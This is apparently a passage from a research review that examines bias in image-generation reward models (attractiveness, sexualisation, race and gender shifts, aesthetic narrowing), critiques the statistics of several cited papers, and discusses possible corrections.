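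More detailed captions usually lowered the correlation on edited portraits, and for ImageReward they removed it. Mannering and colleagues suggest that ImageReward is less affected because its raters' instructions emphasised prompt match, fidelity and harmlessness, whereas Pick-a-Pic asked users to click the image they "personally prefer". The wording experiment's result was in the same direction. But ImageReward also differed in its raters, training images and pretrained model, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the wording.

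Asking raters about fidelity instead of preference would also train the generator toward a different goal. A developer who wants pictures people like still needs to collect preferences. Asking about fidelity and appeal separately would distinguish the two, although the halo effect evidently affects fidelity ratings too.

### Images that override the prompt

ImageReward, PickScore, HPSv2.1 and MPS all score an attractive face from Stable Diffusion 1.5 (2022) higher than an unattractive one from GPT-Image-2 (2026). The attractive face has misshapen irises and unnatural teeth, while the other has no obvious flaws. The team chose this single pair as an illustration, but a program that searches for high scores would find many like it.

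Mannering and colleagues tested such a search with ReNO, which adjusts an image's starting noise in small steps to raise the reward model's score for the finished image, without changing the generator's weights. They used the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face", with HPSv2.1 as the reward model. On a scale from 0 to 1, average predicted attractiveness rose from 0.15 to 0.87 after 20 steps with the generator PixArt-α, and from 0.49 to 0.69 with SDXL-Turbo.

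PixArt-α followed the prompt before the optimisation, so the reward model caused the change. HPSv2.1 also received the prompt, yet its score rose as the images moved away from what the prompt described. Raters' preference for attractive faces may not fully explain this. HPSv2.1 is built on CLIP, and CLIP models often handle negated words poorly. If the model treats "unattractive" much like "attractive", it will reward the wrong face regardless of what raters preferred. Running the same optimisation with plain CLIP would help separate these explanations.

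The team also fine-tuned the weights of Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2.1's score and those of a smaller face generator on PickScore's. In both cases, predicted attractiveness tended to rise over three rounds of training, and the faces became younger and more often female.

### Correcting the scores

A developer can subtract the effect of attractiveness from a score after the reward model has calculated it. Mannering and colleagues adjust each score $S$ with

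$$\hat S = S + \beta_0 A + \beta_1$$

where $A$ is the face's predicted attractiveness. They choose the two constants to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \|S-\hat S\|^2 + \lambda\, I(A;\hat S)$$

The first term keeps the new scores close to the old ones. The second term is the mutual information between attractiveness and the new score, which is zero when knowing one reveals nothing about the other. The number λ balances the two terms.

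For example, with $\beta_0 = -1.2$, a face rated 0.9 for attractiveness loses 1.08 points and one rated 0.4 loses 0.48, so the first face's advantage shrinks by 0.6. The team set the constants with 1,000 images from each generator and tested them on another 9,000. For HPSv3 and images from Stable Diffusion 3.5, the correlation fell from 0.33 to 0.09. The adjustment removed about three-quarters of the linear effect and changed a typical score by only a quarter of a standard deviation.

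The correction assumes that attractiveness and image quality are unrelated apart from the bias. A badly distorted face is both unattractive and poorly made, so subtracting attractiveness also removes some of the penalty for distortion. HPSv3's correlation was 0.35 on images from Stable Diffusion 1.5, which often distorts faces, and 0.09 on those from the much newer FLUX.2. This difference would be expected if part of the correlation came from real defects, although PickScore's results don't follow the same pattern.

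Ordinary preference labels can't show whether the correction works, because the raters who produced them share the bias. A corrected reward model might predict those labels less accurately because the correction succeeded. A better test would use pairs in which the experimenter deliberately damaged one image, choosing the one with the more attractive face in half the pairs.

A generator tuned on the corrected scores could also raise its reward by making faces that the attractiveness network underrates, so that network's errors would become part of the training target. The team tested the corrected scores but did not tune a generator on them.

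### Sexualised content and changes of race

Reward scores also push features other than attractiveness in one direction. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, a Princeton and Harvard audit, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) also used ReNO to optimise images for several reward models. They adjusted the starting noise without retraining the generators, so their results don't measure how tuning changes a generator's weights.

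To test for sexualised content, the team prompted for full-body photos of a man or woman in ordinary situations, such as eating a pizza or riding a bike. A classifier sorted the images into four levels of sexual or otherwise unsafe content, and the team counted every image above the lowest level as flagged. Under PickScore, the share of flagged images rose by 19 percentage points for female subjects and 7 for male subjects. The classifier may be more likely to flag women, but the share of each visible person that was bare skin also rose 2.3 times as much for women as for men.

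The test of race used prompts that named only an occupation, such as a doctor working in a hospital. The generators rarely produce a varied set of people for such prompts, so the team searched for starting noise that would yield, for example, an Asian woman for the doctor prompt. They then optimised that noise for a higher reward and classified the person again by comparing the image with photographs of people who had stated their own race and gender.

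| Reward model | Non-White subjects classified as White after optimisation |
|---|---|
| HPS | 89% |
| ImageReward | 76% |
| CLIP | 36% |

For Black subjects alone, the share was above 80% with both HPS and ImageReward. White subjects almost always stayed White.

When the audit team minimised the score instead of maximising it, non-White subjects mostly kept their classification. The direction of the reward therefore mattered, which is evidence against the explanation that the search had simply found unusual starting points from which any disturbance would return the generator to its usual output. The exact percentages still depend on those starting points and on a classifier that can confuse neighbouring groups.

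Optimisation also changed the gender of people in the images, but the direction differed between tests. Optimising occupation images with ImageReward changed more than 39% of female subjects to male. Optimising Mannering's portraits with HPSv2.1 as the reward changed 61 faces from male to female and three from female to male.

Abdel Magid and colleagues also scored matched images that differed mainly in the subject's race or gender. On average, HPS and ImageReward scored White subjects highest and Asian subjects lowest, even for prompts with unflattering words such as "dishonest". For occupations, the gender differences in scores tended to follow US employment figures, with higher scores for women in jobs that women mostly hold. That pattern seems more likely to come from captioned pictures of nurses and mechanics in the models' training data than from people's preferences.

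### From preference datasets to generated videos

*From Preferences to Prejudice* (Cai, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) tries to trace bias to its origin. It examines the preference labels in HPD v2 and Pick-a-Pic, then reward models trained on such data, and finally video generators tuned with those reward models.

For the datasets, the paper examines pairs in which one image shows a man and the other a woman, grouped by the verb for what the person is doing. Raters favoured men for 18 of 26 verbs in HPD v2 and women for 11 of 18 in Pick-a-Pic. The paper describes the first result as a consistent tendency to prefer men and the second as a relative tendency to prefer women.

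Neither result is strong evidence of a gender preference. If raters had no such preference, each verb would be equally likely to lean either way. A split at least as uneven as 18 to 8 would then occur by chance about 8% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 11 to 7 about 48% of the time. The Pick-a-Pic result is therefore no evidence of a preference for women. Counting verbs also ignores how many pairs each verb has. A test on the pairs that accounts for repeated prompts and raters would be more informative. It would also need to exclude prompts that specify a gender, since a rater who picks the man for "a man cooking" is only following the prompt.

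Cai and colleagues report that White people made up 43% of preferred subjects in HPD v2 and 40% in Pick-a-Pic, and call this a strong preference for White subjects. But these shares are hard to interpret without the share of White people among all the subjects shown. If that share was also 43% in HPD v2, raters chose White subjects at the same rate as other subjects, and if it was 50%, they chose them at a lower rate.

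In the next, better controlled stage, the team used FLUX to make 100 images for each combination of verb, ethnicity and gender, and compared the scores for men and women. On average, HPSv2.0 scored men 0.60 standard deviations higher than women, while CLIP, the model it is built on, scored men 0.07 lower. HPSv2.1 and PickScore scored women higher by 0.10 and 0.12, neither significantly different from CLIP. So only HPSv2.0 clearly acquired an average gender preference during preference training, in the same direction as the weak tendency in its dataset.

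None of the three favoured White subjects more than CLIP did, and HPSv2.0 favoured them least of the seven ethnic groups. That last result contradicts the Princeton and Harvard audit, in which HPS ranked White subjects highest. The audit used matched faces and people at work, while Cai's team used people carrying out everyday activities, so the reward models may respond to something else in the pictures that varies with ethnicity. It is hard to say which ethnic group HPS favours in general until someone scores both sets of images with the same version of the model.

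In the last stage, the team tuned one video generator separately on each of the three reward models' scores. The prompts named an ethnicity but not a gender. The shares below are calculated from the paper's averages.

| Video generator | Videos showing a man | Videos showing a White person when the prompt names no ethnicity |
|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 90% | 89% |
| Tuned on HPSv2.0 | 96% | 87% |
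| Tuned on HPSv2.1 | 61% | 93% |
| Tuned on PickScore | 69% | 88% |

The reward models' scores predict the direction of the gender shifts but not their size. HPSv2.0's gender preference is about six times as large as HPSv2.1's, yet tuning with it shifted the generator about half as far in log-odds. The scores on FLUX images evidently don't capture something that matters during tuning, perhaps because the video generator's frames look different from FLUX images.

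Tuning on HPSv2.1 raised the share of White people from 89% to 93%, although Cai and colleagues conclude that it improved the balance for White subjects. Their measure takes each ethnic group's share and subtracts an equal share, calculated over only the groups that appear. After tuning, only two groups appeared instead of four, so the equal share rose from 25% to 50% and the excess of White people looked smaller. The paper also reports a large fall in Latino representation, but the figure it gives is the change in the gender score for Latino subjects.

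If each generator made 420 videos in this part of the test, as in the paper's other tests, the differences in the share of White people are close to what chance would produce. A large majority of the people in the videos were already White before any preference tuning.

### Raters, training images or the pretrained model

A reward model can be biased even if its raters weren't, because the bias could also come from the images and prompts they judged or from the pretrained model that developers adapted into the reward model.

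To isolate the effect of labels, Cai's team built two artificial preference datasets from the same images of men and women. The man won every comparison in the first dataset and lost every comparison in the second. They trained a reward model on each dataset and used it to tune the video generator. The share of videos showing a man rose from 90% to 98% with the first dataset and fell to 65% with the second. Since only the labels for these pairs differed, the labels must have caused the difference. Real raters are much less one-sided, so the experiment shows that bias in labels can reach the generator, but not that real labels had this effect.

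There is fairly good evidence that the attractiveness bias comes from the labels. PickScore and HPSv2.1 are both adapted from CLIP. Their scores correlated most strongly with attractiveness, while CLIP's correlated most strongly, and negatively, with heavy makeup. The link with attractiveness therefore seems to have appeared during preference training. The ranking study also found the bias directly in people, using real photographs.

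Even unbiased raters could teach a reward model to favour attractive faces. Suppose a generator draws 80% of attractive faces and 60% of other faces without distortion, because its training data has more pictures of fashion models and actors. Raters care only about distortion and choose at random when both faces are clean or both are distorted. Attractive faces would then win 60% of the comparisons between the two groups. If the reward model processes images at low resolution, it may fail to detect the distortion and learn to reward attractiveness instead.

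Prompts may matter more for sexualised content. Pick-a-Pic's users wrote their own prompts, and someone who asks for a sexual image and chooses the more revealing picture has followed the prompt. A reward model trained on enough such choices could learn to favour bare skin in general. Abdel Magid and colleagues cite an earlier investigation that found child sexual abuse material in the dataset. Retraining PickScore without the sexual prompts would show how much of the effect they cause.

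The pretrained model is a likely source of the racial bias, since optimising for plain CLIP turned 36% of non-White subjects White. The much higher figure for HPS suggests that preference training added to the effect, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. ReNO multiplies each reward by a preset weight, and nothing ensures that the weights for CLIP and HPS give the two rewards equal influence on the image. PickScore was also trained on human preferences, but the audit doesn't list it among the reward models with this effect.

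*Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* (Roy, Bhatia and Eger, 2026) provides more evidence against blaming the raters. Its test pairs an image that matches the prompt with one that looks more typical but gets a detail wrong. For instance, a prompt might ask for an animal by a pond with exactly one small branch. The correct image shows a cockroach and one branch, while the incorrect one shows a cat and the wrong number of branches. In the part of the test about people, the incorrect image shows someone who fits a social stereotype.

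| Who or what chose | Correct choices on pairs about people |
|---|---|
| Human majority | 86% |
| ImageReward | 48% |
| HPSv2 | 38% |
| PickScore | 34% |
| CLIPScore (plain CLIP) | 28% |

A model that couldn't count branches or books would be right about half the time. Scores well below 50% mean that the model was biased towards the typical picture. CLIP had the lowest score, so the bias existed before any rater labelled a preference, and preference training may have weakened it slightly.

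Roy and colleagues asked six annotators, all researchers or graduates, which image better matched the prompt. Raters choosing the image they liked best might well have picked the cat. The result therefore shows that people didn't misread the prompt, but it doesn't rule out that they prefer typical pictures.

The remedy depends on the cause. New raters or instructions won't remove an association that CLIP learned from captions, and a better pretrained model won't stop people from favouring attractive faces. To separate the causes, a researcher could collect new labels for one fixed set of images under several instructions, train reward models from two different pretrained models on each set of labels, and score matched faces with every reward model. This would distinguish effects that change with the labels from effects that change with the pretrained model. Varying the images as well would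 test whether they also contribute.

### One aesthetic target and the range of art

Some critics object to a shared standard of beauty even if every rater sincerely holds it. In *Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) argue that reward models and tuned generators impose an average taste on people who have asked for something else. When they prompted generators for deliberately ugly, gloomy or disordered images, the generators often returned conventionally beautiful ones. Reward models gave low scores to images that matched the prompts, and tended to do the same with real abstract artworks.

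This complaint is serious when the user has been explicit. Someone who asks for muddy colours and gets a glowing sunset has received a worse result, even if most raters would prefer the sunset. The raters' instructions may contribute to the problem. HPD v2's rule that a clean image beats a distorted one makes sense when the distortion is accidental, but it leads raters to the wrong choice when the user wanted distortion.

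*We Built a Salon, We Called It Alignment* makes a more sweeping argument from the history of art. A reward model trained on Parisian taste in the 1860s would have given Manet's *Olympia* a low score. According to the paper, new movements have historically had to be rejected by their contemporaries, so a generator fitted to present preferences suppresses the work that might start one. But most rejected pictures were never rediscovered, so a developer can't tell from a low score whether an image is a future masterpiece or a bad picture. The example is a reason to keep unusual images possible, but not to favour them.

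The philosophical paper *Aesthetic Value and the AI Alignment Problem* reaches the related conclusion that people do not want AI to match human values completely in aesthetics, unlike in cases where a mismatch would endanger lives or wellbeing.

Most users probably want pictures that look good. Somebody who types "a portrait of a woman" has given no sign of wanting a gloomy or awkward one, and the raters' choices are decent evidence of what that person would like. Mannering's participants preferred attractive faces even when asked about fidelity, so a generator that didn't reflect this preference would probably disappoint many people. A good-looking default is a reasonable choice for a product because the preference is real, even if it is called a bias.

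But the reply only covers prompts that don't specify how attractive a face should be. It doesn't justify generating an attractive face when the prompt asks for an unattractive one. Preference pairs also can't fully support the reply, because raters choose one picture at a time and never say how a whole collection should look. Someone could prefer the more attractive face in every pair and still dislike a crowd scene where everyone looks like a fashion model.

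A developer can keep pleasant images as the default and still respect explicit requests. Mannering and colleagues propose that attractiveness should affect a score only when the prompt mentions it. That rule would suit a leaderboard that compares generators' technical quality, but it may be too strict for an app whose users want flattering portraits. Either way, the developer would need to include prompts for plain, ugly and disordered images in the preference data and instruct raters to reward the picture the user asked for.
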